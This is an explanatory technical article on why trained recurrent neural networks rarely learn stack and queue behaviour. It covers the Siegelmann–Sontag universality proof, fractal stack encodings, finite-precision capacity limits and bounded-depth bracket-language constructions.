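# Why recurrent neural networks struggle to learn stack and queue behaviour, and how that limitation is tested

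## Stacks, queues and recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers from each step to the next. RNNs were the standard tool for speech recognition and machine translation until transformers replaced them in most language work. Although an RNN with the right weights can in theory compute anything a computer can, RNNs trained on examples rarely learn to behave like a stack or a queue, two of the simplest memories in computer science. They learn to handle sequences of the lengths in their training data but fail on longer ones.

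### Two ways to store a sequence

A stack is a memory in which the last item added is the first removed. Its operations are push, which puts an item on top, and pop, which removes and returns the top item. A queue is a memory in which the first item added is the first removed. Its operations are enqueue, which adds an item at the back, and dequeue, which removes and returns the front item.

If the input is 1, 1, 0, three pushes leave the stack holding 1, 1, 0 from bottom to top, and three pops then return 0, 1, 1. Three enqueue operations leave the queue holding 1, 1, 0 from front to back, and three dequeue operations then return 1, 1, 0. The stack and the queue hold the same contents and differ only in which end items leave from.

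Reversing a string is the basic stack task, and copying a string is the basic queue task. *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks* (2018) uses reversal as a baseline test of whether a network can learn to use a stack, since pushing every input symbol and then popping them all solves it. *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* (Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues, 2015) tests both reversal and copying. Its networks read a string and then a separator symbol before they have to produce the string again, forwards or backwards. They must therefore store the whole string until the separator arrives, whereas a network that could output each symbol on arrival would need no memory to copy it.

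### The recurrent network and its training

The simple RNN, also called an Elman network after Jeffrey Elman's design of 1990, has one update rule:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)

Here x_t is a vector representing the input item at step t, and h_t is the hidden state, the vector of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. The matrices W and U and the vector b are the weights, which stay the same at every step. The function tanh maps each entry to a value between −1 and 1. A further matrix turns h_t into an output, typically a probability for each possible next symbol. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) describes the hidden state as a constant-size summary of everything the network has read so far. The equation has no built-in push or pop operation, so the network can behave like a stack only if the values in W, U and b produce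 that behaviour.

Training sets a recurrent network's weights by gradient descent, using backpropagation through time. This procedure first unrolls the network, so that a sequence of 40 items becomes a chain of 40 copies of the update rule, all with the same weights. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. The procedure then works backwards from the last step, using the chain rule to calculate how a small change in each weight at each step would affect the loss. Training adds up these effects for each weight, moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many sequences.

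In the backward pass, the link between an output and an earlier input is a product with one factor for each step between them, and each factor is the matrix U scaled by the slope of tanh. Long products of this kind tend to shrink towards zero or grow without limit, which researchers call the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. Stack and queue tasks are exposed to these problems because they require the network to store symbols over many steps. To copy a string of length n, the network must store every symbol for about n steps. To reverse the string, it must store the first symbol for about 2n steps and the last for almost none.

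Two later designs, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), reduce the problem with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step and multiplies entry by entry into another vector. A value near 0 removes most of an entry, and a value near 1 leaves it almost unchanged. The LSTM carries a second vector, the memory cell, alongside its hidden state. Its gates control how much of the old cell is kept, how much new information is added, and how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. The GRU has no separate cell. It uses a single update gate to blend the old state with a new candidate state, which Cotterell and colleagues compare to a valve mixing hot and cold water. A reset gate controls how much the old state influences the candidate.

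### Machines that serve as yardsticks

Researchers define precisely what a network can and cannot do by comparing it with idealised machines that differ in their memory. They make this comparison using formal languages, which are sets of strings. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and no others.

The weakest of these machines is the finite automaton, whose only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. The current state and the input symbol determine the next state, and some states count as accepting. An automaton with two states can track whether a string contains an even number of 1s. But no finite automaton can recognise a^n b^n, the strings in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. It would need a different state for each possible count of a's, and that count has no upper limit.

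A counter machine is a finite automaton with one or more unbounded counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. One counter is enough for a^n b^n, going up on each a and down on each b. One is also enough for Dyck-1, the language of correctly nested brackets of a single type, by checking that the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero. Dyck-k has k types of bracket, and counting is not enough when k is 2 or more. Two counters, one for round brackets and one for square, would wrongly accept ( [ ) ], because each type balances and the counters don't record the order in which the brackets opened.

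A pushdown automaton is a finite automaton with one stack. Its next move depends on its state, the input symbol and the top of the stack. For Dyck-2, it pushes each opening bracket and, at each closing bracket, pops one and checks that the types match, so the stack keeps the open brackets in order. A counter is a stack that holds only one kind of symbol, so its height is the only information it stores. A queue automaton has a queue instead of a stack. A Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer, has an unlimited tape that it can read and rewrite while moving in either direction.

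A finite automaton with one stack is less powerful than a Turing machine because it has to remove the symbols at the top of the stack to read those further down. Suppose the machine must check that the two halves of an input match, and the input is 110, then a marker, then 110 again. After the first half, the stack holds 1, 1, 0 with the 0 on top. The first symbol of the second half has to match the 1 at the bottom, which the machine can reach only by popping everything above it. The automaton can record a few popped symbols in its states, but not arbitrarily many.

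With a second stack, a machine can store the symbols it pops from the first instead of discarding them. Cotterell and colleagues explain that the two stacks then act as the tape of a Turing machine. One holds everything to the left of the reading position and the other holds everything to the right, so popping a symbol from one and pushing it onto the other moves the reading position. A machine with two stacks can therefore compute whatever a Turing machine can.

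An automaton with a single queue can also simulate a Turing machine. It stores the entire tape in the queue, with one marker for the reading position and another for the end of the tape. It rotates the queue by moving symbols from the front to the back, which restores the original order after a full round, and it makes its change when the position marker reaches the front. To move the marker left, it holds one symbol in its finite state until it has read the next. Each step of the Turing machine takes a whole rotation, so the method is slow. The automaton must also be able to take any number of steps between input symbols. An RNN ordinarily makes one update per symbol, so attaching a queue does not by itself make it a general-purpose computer.

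The linguist Noam Chomsky arranged languages in a hierarchy in 1956, and each level corresponds to a type of machine. The table follows the version in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) and adds a^n b^n and Dyck-k.

| Level | Machine | Memory besides its states | Example languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite automaton | None | Some 0s followed by some 1s, in any numbers |
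| Context-free | Pushdown automaton | One stack | a^n b^n; palindromes; Dyck-k |
| Context-sensitive | Linear bounded automaton | A tape limited by the length of the input | Repeated words (ww), such as 110110 |
| Recursively enumerable | Turing machine | An unlimited tape | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt |

Each level contains the ones above it in the table. Counter machines do not fit neatly into this hierarchy. When limited to one step per input symbol, they can recognise a^n b^n and even a^n b^n c^n, which no machine with a single stack can recognise, but they cannot recognise palindromes. Without that time limit, a machine with two counters is as powerful as a Turing machine, so researchers working on neural networks usually use "counter machine" to mean the time-limited version.

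When a task produces an output, its place in the hierarchy depends on the mapping from input to output. Reversal maps binary strings to binary strings, and the set of all binary strings is regular. But the mapping requires a stack, so Delétang and colleagues rank reversal as context-free. They rank duplicating a string one level higher, as context-sensitive, although copying seems easier to people. This is because the hierarchy has a level that corresponds to a stack but none that corresponds to a queue.

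### Three separate questions

Published claims about what RNNs can do seem to contradict one another, largely because they answer different questions.

Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that some weights do let a recurrent network reproduce stack and queue behaviour, provided that the numbers in its hidden state have unlimited precision and the network has unlimited time. The digits of a single number can then encode an entire stack. The proof constructs the weights by hand and does not show whether any training procedure would find them.

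On every real computer, each number in a network occupies a fixed number of bits, a condition called finite precision. A fixed-size hidden state then has a finite number of possible values, which makes the network a finite automaton, though often an enormous one. In the copying and reversal tasks of Grefenstette and colleagues, strings were drawn from an alphabet of 128 symbols, so each symbol carries 7 bits and a random string of length 128 carries 896 bits. A network that can return every such string needs at least 2^896 distinct states when the separator arrives. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) states that with unbounded precision and time, recurrent networks are as powerful as Turing machines, but that under realistic precision they collapse to finite-state machines. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent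 Language Models*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) point out that both results are correct and differ because they make different assumptions about arithmetic. They also show that in one family of recurrent models, the same architecture cannot keep a count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic but can do so with unsigned integers.

Length generalisation, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training data, is the usual test of whether a network has learned a procedure or only fitted its training examples. Grefenstette and colleagues trained networks on strings of 8 to 64 symbols and tested them on strings of 65 to 128. Their best plain LSTM for copying copied 98% of strings without error at the training lengths, but only 1% at the longer lengths. For reversal, the figures were 95% and 4%.

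A failure of this kind does not settle whether some weights would solve the task, because gradient descent cannot search every setting. Delétang and colleagues remark that gradient descent can leave a theoretically universal network non-universal in practice. When an architecture failed in their experiments, they concluded only that their training method had not found working weights.

The gap between what a network can compute and what it learns in training is clearest when someone has built the correct network by hand. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built an LSTM for a^n b^n, which needs only a counter. Its hidden state has three numbers. One entry of its memory cell goes up by 1 at each a and down by 1 at each b, and the network predicts the end of the string when that entry returns to zero. The network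 is correct for every n, and it made no errors when tested on every n up to 1,500.

They then trained LSTMs of the same shape in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the usual safeguards against overfitting. The network with the best validation loss was trained on strings up to n = 21. It was correct up to n = 72 but at n = 73 began to accept strings with one b too few. Its memory contained an approximate counter that drifted as the string went on. The validation strings used to select the network went up to n = 71, so it was reliable only one step beyond the range it was selected on.

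Numerical precision does not explain the failure. This network stopped counting correctly at 73, but a 32-bit floating-point number can exactly represent every whole number up to about 16 million.

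## The proof that recurrent networks are computationally universal

A computing device is universal if it can carry out every computation that a Turing machine can. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag gave the first proof that a recurrent network of fixed size, built only from weighted sums and a squashing function, can be universal. Their 1991 paper, *Turing computability with neural nets*, used fewer than 100,000 units and an encoding that made the network exponentially slower than the machine it simulated. Their 1992 paper, *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, reduced the network to 1,058 units and the slowdown to a constant factor by storing a whole stack in the digits of a single number.

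### The theorem and its assumptions

Their network is a simple RNN whose units apply the saturated-linear function σ instead of tanh. This function leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, turns negative values into 0 and turns values above 1 into 1. The network has two input lines. One carries the bits of the input string. The other stays at 1 while the string lasts and then drops to 0, which distinguishes a 0 in the data from the end of the data. Two output units follow the same convention.

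The theorem states that for every function on binary strings that a Turing machine can compute, some network of this kind, with finitely many units and rational weights, computes it too. If the Turing machine needs T steps on an input of length n, the network begins its answer after 4T steps plus a number of steps at most proportional to n. If the machine never halts, the network never signals an answer. Some Turing machines can run any other from a description of it, so a single network with fixed weights can compute anything a Turing machine can. That network has 1,058 units. In the 1995 journal version, Siegelmann and Sontag reduced the number to 886 and removed the factor of four, so that each network step simulates one machine step.

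The proof makes generous assumptions about arithmetic and time. The network's weights and state are rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers), and it calculates with them exactly, however many digits they have. It can also keep running after the input ends, for as long as the computation takes.

The result depends on the kind of numbers the network uses. If each unit can output only 0 or 1, a network of N units has at most 2^N states and is a finite automaton. With real weights, whose digits can go on for ever without a pattern, a network can do more than any Turing machine, as Siegelmann and Sontag found in *Analog computation via neural networks* (1994). Yang explains how in *Turing Machines and RNNs*. The strings of any language can be listed in order of length, and the list can be written as the digits of one infinite expansion. A network with that number among its weights can compare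 its input with each string on the list until it finds a match or reaches a longer string. Such networks can decide any language, including those no computer can decide, because the answers are already in the weight. Siegelmann and Sontag restricted the weights to rational numbers to exclude this.

### A stack in the digits of one number

Siegelmann and Sontag write the contents of a binary stack as a base-4 number x between 0 and 1. The top of the stack is the first digit after the point. A stored 0 becomes the digit 1, a stored 1 becomes the digit 3, and an empty stack is x = 0.

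To push a bit s, the network replaces x with x/4 + (2s+1)/4. Dividing by 4 moves every digit one place to the right, and the second term fills the place this frees. To pop, the network replaces x with 4x − (2s+1), where s is the bit on top. Pushing 1, 1, 0 and then popping three times gives these values:

| Operation | Calculation | New x | Base-4 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push 1 | 0/4 + 3/4 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
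| Push 1 | 0.75/4 + 3/4 | 0.9375 | 0.33 |
| Push 0 | 0.9375/4 + 1/4 | 0.484375 | 0.133 |
| Pop, returning 0 | 4 × 0.484375 − 1 | 0.9375 | 0.33 |
| Pop, returning 1 | 4 × 0.9375 − 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| Pop, returning 1 | 4 × 0.75 − 3 | 0 | none |

The network needs the top bit before it can subtract the right amount, and a single unit computes that bit as σ(4x − 2). Whatever the lower bits are, x is at least 0.25 and less than 0.5 when the top bit is 0, and at least 0.75 and less than 1 when the top bit is 1. So 4x − 2 is negative when the top bit is 0 and at least 1 when the top bit is 1, and σ turns these values into exactly 0 and exactly 1. For example, when x is 0.484375, 4x − 2 is −0.0625, which σ turns into 0. A second unit computes σ(4x), which is 0 for an empty stack and 1 for any other.

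Ordinary binary digits would leave no such gap. A stack with a 0 on top of ten 1s would have the value 0.4995, and a stack holding only a 1 would have the value 0.5. Because σ rises linearly from 0 to 1, a unit would need a weight of about 2,000 to output 0 for the first stack and 1 for the second. Each further 1 in the first stack would double that weight, so no fixed weight would work for stacks of every depth. Binary would also give the same value to an empty stack and a stack holding only a 0.

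The gaps recur at every depth. Among the stacks with a 0 on top, those with another 0 beneath it lie between 0.3125 and 0.375, and those with a 1 beneath it lie between 0.4375 and 0.5. Mathematicians call a set with this nested pattern of gaps a Cantor set, and later papers call the scheme fractal encoding. The scheme also works for larger alphabets. Yang, for example, keeps one number for each stack symbol, and a push divides all the numbers by 3 and adds 2/3 to the one for the new symbol.

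### From stacks to a Turing machine

The network must also select an operation based on the state of the simulated machine. Multiplying an operation's result by a control bit would switch it on or off, but the units of a simple RNN only add their inputs. In 1987, Jordan Pollack designed a universal network whose connections could multiply, and he conjectured that universality required such connections.

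Siegelmann and Sontag showed that they are not, because σ can do the switching. If c is a control bit and x lies between 0 and 1, then σ(x + c − 1) equals x when c is 1 and 0 when c is 0. Applied to two bits, the same formula gives 1 only when both are 1, so these units can also carry out the logic of a finite automaton.

Each step of the simulated machine takes four network updates. In the first, the network reads the top bit of both stacks and tests whether they are empty. In the second, it combines these readings with the current state. In the third, it computes the next state and, for each stack, the values that would result from leaving it alone, pushing 0, pushing 1 and popping. σ reduces all but the chosen value to 0. In the fourth, the network adds these values, which leaves the chosen one. Simulating a two-stack machine with s states takes 12s + 50 units. Siegelmann and Sontag estimated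 that a universal machine needs 84 states, which gives 1,058 units, a figure they described as very conservative.

Two such numbers represent a Turing machine's tape as two stacks. Suppose the tape holds 1, 1, 0 and the machine is reading the 0. The left stack, which here includes the symbol being read, has the value 0.484375, and the right stack is empty. To move one place left, the network pops the 0 from the left stack and pushes it onto the right one. The left stack's value becomes 0.9375 and the right stack's becomes 0.25, and the machine is now reading the middle 1. To overwrite a symbol, the network pops the old one and pushes the new one.

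One unit loads the input onto the tape by pushing each arriving bit while the second input line stays at 1. This stores the whole string as a single number. In Yang's version, the network then moves the symbols one at a time from the left stack to the right until it is back at the start of the input, and then begins the computation.

### A queue needs a second number

The digits of one number can also hold a queue, but each new symbol has to go behind all the others. Grüning (2005), in *Dynamic representations of stack- and queue-like syntactic structures*, trained simple RNNs on languages that require each kind of memory and described the solutions the networks learned as simple dynamical systems. Kirov and Frank (2011), in *Processing of nested and cross-serial dependencies*, set out the equations for a stack and a queue that Grüning proposed in later work.

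In the queue version, x holds the stored string and a second variable, y, marks where the next symbol goes. To enqueue a symbol, the network multiplies it by y, adds the result to x, and shrinks y. To dequeue, it reads and removes the first digit of x, as it does to pop a stack. Grüning's equations use binary digits. With the base-4 digits of Siegelmann and Sontag, y starts at 1/4, and enqueuing a bit s replaces x with x + (2s+1)y and then y with y/4.

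| Operation | New x | Base-4 digits of x | New y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enqueue 1 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.0625 |
| Enqueue 1 | 0.9375 | 0.33 | 0.015625 |
| Enqueue 0 | 0.953125 | 0.331 | 0.00390625 |
| Dequeue, returning 1 | 0.8125 | 0.31 | 0.015625 |
| Dequeue, returning 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |
| Dequeue, returning 0 | 0 | none | 0.25 |

Each dequeue moves the remaining digits one place forward, so the network must multiply y by 4 to keep it marking the first free slot. A network that stores a whole string before recalling any of it can skip that adjustment.

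A queue requires more of the network than a stack does because of y. A push treats every symbol the same way, whatever the stack already holds, but an enqueue depends on how many symbols are waiting, so the network has to keep track of that number. The enqueue also multiplies the input bit by y. The network can compute this product as σ(y + s − 1), but this takes an extra unit and an extra stage of calculation, while a push only adds the input with a fixed weight.

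The additions also become very small. The eighth symbol to enter a queue changes x by less than 0.00005, whereas a push always writes to the first digit. Each dequeue multiplies an error in x by 4, so an error made when the first symbol enters the queue is 16,384 times as large by the time the eighth symbol reaches the front. In a stack of eight symbols, an error made at the first push returns to its original size, because the seven later pushes shrink it by as much as the seven pops enlarge it.

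Kirov and Frank describe an alternative in which the network inserts new symbols at the front, as in a stack, and uses y during recall as a pointer to the digit it should read. This makes writing simpler but reading harder, and the network still needs the second variable.

Grüning reported that simple RNNs learn queue-like languages less easily than stack-like ones, and Kirov and Frank suggested that the extra variable may be why their own queue networks took longer to train. They also noted that Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater got the opposite result in 1999, when their networks made fewer errors on a queue-like task than on a stack-like one.

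### Time to compute after the input ends

Siegelmann and Sontag's network first loads the entire input, then computes for as long as the simulated machine runs. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) call this extra computing period "thinking" time and point out that the RNNs used in language processing have none. These networks read a symbol, update once, predict the next symbol, and stop when the input ends. If such a network simulates one machine step per update, it can simulate only n steps on an input of length n, but comparing two halves of a string on a single tape by moving back and forth between them takes a number of steps that grows with the square of n.

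This restriction rules out universal computation but still allows most stack behaviour. Checking nested brackets and reversing a string both take a single push or pop per symbol, and the 1995 construction simulates each step of a stack machine in one update, so it needs no extra time for these tasks. Grüning's queue also performs one operation per symbol. A queue built from two stacks would need extra time, because the network would have to move all n stored symbols from one stack to the other, reversing their order, before it could output the first.

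Chen and colleagues also extended the theorem to networks with the ReLU function, which turns negative values into 0 and leaves all others unchanged. The saturated-linear function can be written with two ReLUs as σ(v) = ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1). For example, σ(3) = 3 − 2 = 1. Each unit of the original network therefore becomes a pair of ReLU units, and every unit that used its output now uses the difference between the pair's outputs.

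Even without thinking time, a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine by running one step per input symbol, given a long enough input. Chen and colleagues used a network that does this while reading a string of identical symbols, with the machine started on an empty tape. They set the network's predictions so that the probability of the string ending shrinks rapidly as the string grows, unless the machine halts, after which an end eventually becomes almost certain. All the finite strings together receive less than 15% of the probability if the machine never halts, and all of it if it halts. No algorithm can determine, for every such network, which case applies, because it would solve the halting problem. By a similar argument, they proved that no algorithm can decide for every pair of such networks whether the two assign the same probabilities to all strings. In exact arithmetic,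 there is therefore no general way to check a network against a reference network at every length.

### From existing weights to learned weights

The proof calculates a network's weights from the rules of the machine it simulates, whereas training must find weights from examples, so the theorem does not predict what training will find. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) describes a software package that turns a Turing machine's rules into a network that carries out one step of the machine in each forward pass. For the Siegelmann–Sontag network, the package finds the weights by solving a least-squares problem over the machine's configurations, so the user does not train the network.

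The theorem affects how researchers interpret training failures. Christiansen and Chater attributed the limited performance of trained simple RNNs on nested and queue-like sequences to the architecture. Kirov and Frank replied that the learning algorithm may be responsible, because a network of this broad type can simulate any Turing machine when its weights are hand-coded.

Most of the hand-built weights are simple numbers such as 1/4 and 4, but the stack works at every depth only if they are exactly right. Suppose training found every weight correctly except one, so that popping multiplied x by 4.04 instead of 4. Starting from 0.484375, three pops would still return 0, 1, 1, but they would leave x at about 0.498 instead of 0. The emptiness test would then give 1, and the network would return a fourth symbol, a 0 that was never pushed. Each pop roughly quadruples the existing error, so every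 further symbol on the stack requires the weight to be about four times as accurate. A network trained on short strings can fit them perfectly with weights that are slightly wrong.

### Digits that grow with the contents

Exact arithmetic is the assumption that matters most for stacks and queues. Every symbol adds one base-4 digit, or two binary digits, to x, so a stack of n bits requires 2n binary digits in a single number. Only the state grows in this way, and Chen and colleagues note that rational numbers of small precision are enough for the weights. Hardware that rounds x to a fixed number of bits loses the last digits first, and these represent the oldest symbols in a stack and the newest in a queue.

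*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) gives a bound in the other direction. If each number in an RNN's state has s bits, where s grows no faster than some power of the input length n, a Turing machine can simulate the network using working memory proportional to s or to the logarithm of n, whichever is larger. Any memory beyond logarithmic growth therefore comes from the extra digits. If s grows only with the logarithm of n, the state can count to n but cannot store n arbitrary symbols.

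Siegelmann returned to the problem three decades after the first proof. In *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chung and Siegelmann (2021) describe unbounded precision as impractical to implement and biologically implausible. They distinguish it from infinite precision: the tape holds finitely many symbols at any moment, so each number needs only finitely many digits, but no fixed number of digits is enough for every computation. They first streamlined the original construction to 40 units and three network steps per Turing machine step, then replaced the numbers of growing precision with a growing supply of units.

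The growing memory module is a stack of units, each holding a number of limited precision. Two units in the network control it. When the push unit takes a value above 0, the module adds a new unit with that value to the top of the stack. When the pop unit falls to 0, the module removes the top unit and passes the value of the next one to the network. Each unit in the stack holds up to p tape symbols, using the same kind of fractal encoding as before.

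The network keeps only the symbols nearest the reading position in its own units. With p = 3 and eight symbols to the left of that position, for instance, the network holds two and the module holds the other six in two units. The network fetches another group from the module when it runs out of symbols and sends a group back when it has too many. The units far down in the module stay unchanged for long periods, so the time per step does not depend on how much the memory holds. With two modules, one for each side of the tape, a network of 54 units can simulate any Turing machine, even if each unit has room for only two symbols.

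This answers the objection about precision, but the unlimited memory still has to be somewhere. Chung and Siegelmann list the options as unbounded precision in some units, an unbounded number of units, or a separate memory that grows. In their solution, the network acts as a finite automaton and the modules supply the two stacks. The push and pop operations are built into the modules, so the proof does not show a recurrent network producing stack behaviour from its own fixed-size state. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* also separates control from memory, reaching universality by giving a finite-precision recurrent controller access to an external tape.

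Chung and Siegelmann also leave training aside. Their modules push and pop in all-or-nothing steps, which are not differentiable, so backpropagation cannot train them directly. They suggest building a differentiable version or using reinforcement learning. They point out that existing networks with a differentiable stack, such as the one by Grefenstette and colleagues, can simulate their modules, and that the universality proof therefore covers those networks too.

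Chung and Siegelmann's theorem for bounded-precision networks without the modules covers only Turing machines with a fixed-length tape. The number of units the network needs is proportional to the tape length divided by the precision p, so a longer tape requires more units or more digits in each unit.

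## How much a network with finite precision can store

A network with finite precision can store only a fixed amount of information about the contents of a stack or queue. A counting argument gives an upper limit on this amount that holds for any choice of weights.

### The counting argument

Suppose a network must read n arbitrary bits and a separator, and then reproduce the bits. Its output after the separator depends only on its state at that point. If two of the 2^n possible strings lead to the same state, the network gives the same output for both, and at least one output is wrong. The network therefore needs at least 2^n distinguishable states. A state made of d numbers with p bits each has 2^(dp) possible values, so it can hold at most dp bits.

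A simple RNN with 256 units of 32 bits each can store at most 8,192 bits. An LSTM with 256 units can store twice as much, because it has a memory cell as well as a hidden state. The limit is the same for a stack and a queue, because it does not depend on the order in which the symbols come out. No network of fixed size and precision can hold a stack or queue that grows without limit. Adding weights without adding units does not help, because the weights are the same for every input and so carry no information about the string the network has just read.

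In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) worked out how quickly copying fails when strings exceed a network's capacity. A network with S possible states can produce at most S different outputs after the separator. An alphabet of D symbols gives D^L strings of length L, so if the strings are random, the network copies at most a fraction S/D^L of them without error. For binary strings, each bit beyond capacity halves that fraction, so a network whose state is ten bits too small copies at most one string in 1,024. This limit applies to whole strings, and the same network could still return all but ten of the symbols correctly and guess the rest.

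### Finite precision and the regular languages

The number of states also determines which languages a network can recognise. In *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, Korsky and Berwick (2019) proved that simple RNNs with finite precision recognise exactly the regular languages, which are the languages that finite automata recognise. Their proof converts networks into automata and vice versa.

A network can be converted into an automaton with one state for every possible hidden state. The network's update rule determines which state follows each symbol, and the automaton accepts in the states where the network's output indicates acceptance.

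An automaton can be converted into a network of ReLU units, with one unit for each pair of an input symbol and a state. The unit for the last symbol read and the current state has the value 1, and all the others have the value 0. When a new symbol arrives, a unit receives 1 if its symbol matches the new one, and another 1 if its symbol would take the automaton from the current state to the unit's state. Each unit then subtracts 1 from its total, so only the unit that met both conditions ends at 1.

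The two-state automaton that checks for an even number of 1s has two input symbols, so it becomes a network of four units. If the count so far is even and the next symbol is 1, the unit for "1, odd" receives both the input signal and the previous state's signal. The unit for "1, even" receives only the input signal, and the unit for "0, even" receives only the previous state's signal. Training can produce a similar arrangement. Delétang and colleagues trained an RNN on this task and found that its hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of last symbol and running result.

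Korsky and Berwick proved the same theorem for GRUs. The theorem rules out a stack that works at every depth, but not one that works up to a large fixed depth. Every finite set of strings is a regular language, so a finite automaton can recognise, for example, all palindromes of up to 1,000 bits.

Some papers define finite precision more loosely. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) allows the number of bits in each unit to grow with the logarithm of the string length n, which lets an LSTM act as a counter machine. With a fixed number of bits, the LSTM is a finite automaton. It cannot implement an unbounded stack under either definition. If each of 256 units has log2 n bits, for instance, the state cannot store every string longer than about 3,000 bits.

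### When rounding destroys a stack held in one number

A particular encoding may store much less than the counting argument allows. The one-number stack of Siegelmann and Sontag uses two binary digits for each bit it stores. In a 32-bit floating-point number, the significand, which holds the digits, has effectively 24 bits, so the stack can hold 12 bits. The exponent adds no room because the value of a non-empty stack always lies between 0.25 and 1.

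The effect of the 13th push depends on the stack's contents. If every symbol is 0, the exact result needs 25 significant binary digits, and rounding returns the number to its value after 12 pushes. Later pushes of 0 also change nothing, so after 20 such pushes the stack appears empty after only 12 pops. If every symbol is 1, the value after 12 pushes is 1 − 2^−24, the largest 32-bit number below 1, and the 13th push rounds it up to exactly 1. A pop then gives 4 × 1 − 3 = 1, so every later pop also returns 1.

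Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, put the limit for the same encoding at "roughly 15 zeros" but give no calculation. They may have divided 31 bits by two, counting every bit except the sign, but eight of those bits belong to the exponent. By either figure, the encoding behind the universality proof fails on a stack of fewer than 20 symbols. The limit rises to 26 with 64-bit numbers, whose significands have 53 bits, and falls to four or five with the two common 16-bit formats. A queue stored in one 32-bit number also holds at most 12 waiting symbols, although each dequeue frees a place.

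Trained networks may use even less of the available precision. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added a little noise to the activation function of their networks. The units saturated, settling near the ends of their range, and the hidden states formed separate clusters like the states of an automaton. These networks stayed stable on arbitrarily long strings and returned to the right cluster after random disturbances. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) describes how this stability reduces a unit's effective precision. When a sigmoid unit settles near 0 or 1, small changes in its input barely alter its output.

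A fully saturated unit holds one bit, even if the hardware can represent more values. A stack encoded in a single number needs an unsaturated unit, because it stores information in the number's smallest digits. Each pop also multiplies any error by 4, so a disturbance of 0.001 exceeds 1 after five pops.

### Stacks of bounded depth

Real inputs may not need an unbounded stack. In "the rat the cat the dog chased bit died", a reader has to remember three nouns until their verbs appear in reverse order. Few people find such sentences easy to follow, and *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) cites studies showing that such nesting rarely goes deeper than three levels in natural language. The paper therefore studies Dyck-(k,m), the language of correctly nested brackets of k types with at most m open at once.

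This language is regular because only finitely many stacks are possible. With 100,000 bracket types, comparable to a vocabulary of words, and a depth of three, a network that gives each possible stack its own unit, much as Korsky and Berwick's does, would need about 10^20 units. Hewitt and colleagues constructed an LSTM that needs 150. Their networks store the symbols on the stack separately, so the number of units grows in proportion to m log k, whereas the number of possible stacks grows as k^m.

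The construction divides the hidden state into m slots, each holding the code for one open bracket. In the simple RNN, slot 1 always holds the top of the stack. A push shifts every slot one place down and writes the new bracket into slot 1, and a pop shifts every slot one place up. Multiplying by a fixed matrix can perform either shift, but the two shifts need different matrices, and a simple RNN applies the same recurrent matrix at every step.

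They solve this by giving the network two copies of the slots, a push half and a pop half, one of which is always empty. At each step the recurrent matrix reads both halves and sends a copy shifted down to the push half and a copy shifted up to the pop half. The input symbol then adds a large negative number to every unit in the half that does not apply, and the squashing function sets those units to 0. Korsky and Berwick use the same idea to build a one-number stack, with one unit for the value after a push and another for the value after a pop.

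The LSTM's gates make the second copy unnecessary. Its memory cell holds the stack with the bottom in slot 1, so stored brackets never move. For a push, the network sends the new bracket to every slot, but the input gate is open only at the first free one. For a pop, the forget gate erases the top slot and keeps those below it. The output gate passes only the top slot into the hidden state, which the other gates use to locate the top.

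The table follows both networks through four brackets with room for three, with a dot for each empty slot.

| Symbol read | Simple RNN: push half | Simple RNN: pop half | LSTM: memory cell | LSTM: hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( · · | · · · | ( · · | ( · · |
| [ | [ ( · | · · · | ( [ · | · [ · |
| ] | · · · | ( · · | ( · · | ( · · |
| ( | ( ( · | · · · | ( ( · | · ( · |

The simplest code for a bracket uses k units, one for each bracket type, and sets the unit for that bracket's type to 1. A binary code needs only about log2 k units, but the output layer reads a slot through a weighted sum, and a sum that detects the code 01 also responds to 11. Hewitt and colleagues solve this by storing each code with its complement, so that 01 becomes 0110 and 11 becomes 1100. With some further units for reading the code, a simple RNN needs 6m⌈log2 k⌉ − 2m units to hold a stack m deep, and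 an LSTM needs half as many. For two bracket types, this comes to 4m and 2m, so 256 units can hold a stack 64 deep in a simple RNN and 128 deep in an LSTM.

A network must distinguish k^m full stacks, so by the counting argument it needs at least (m log2 k)/p units, and the number of units must grow at least in proportion to m log k. The construction is optimal only up to a constant factor, which is large here. A stack of 64 brackets of two types carries 64 bits, but the state that holds it has 8,192. The construction uses so little of this capacity because its units take only the values 0 and 1. This restriction also keeps its contents from drifting as the string gets longer, unlike those of a one-number stack.

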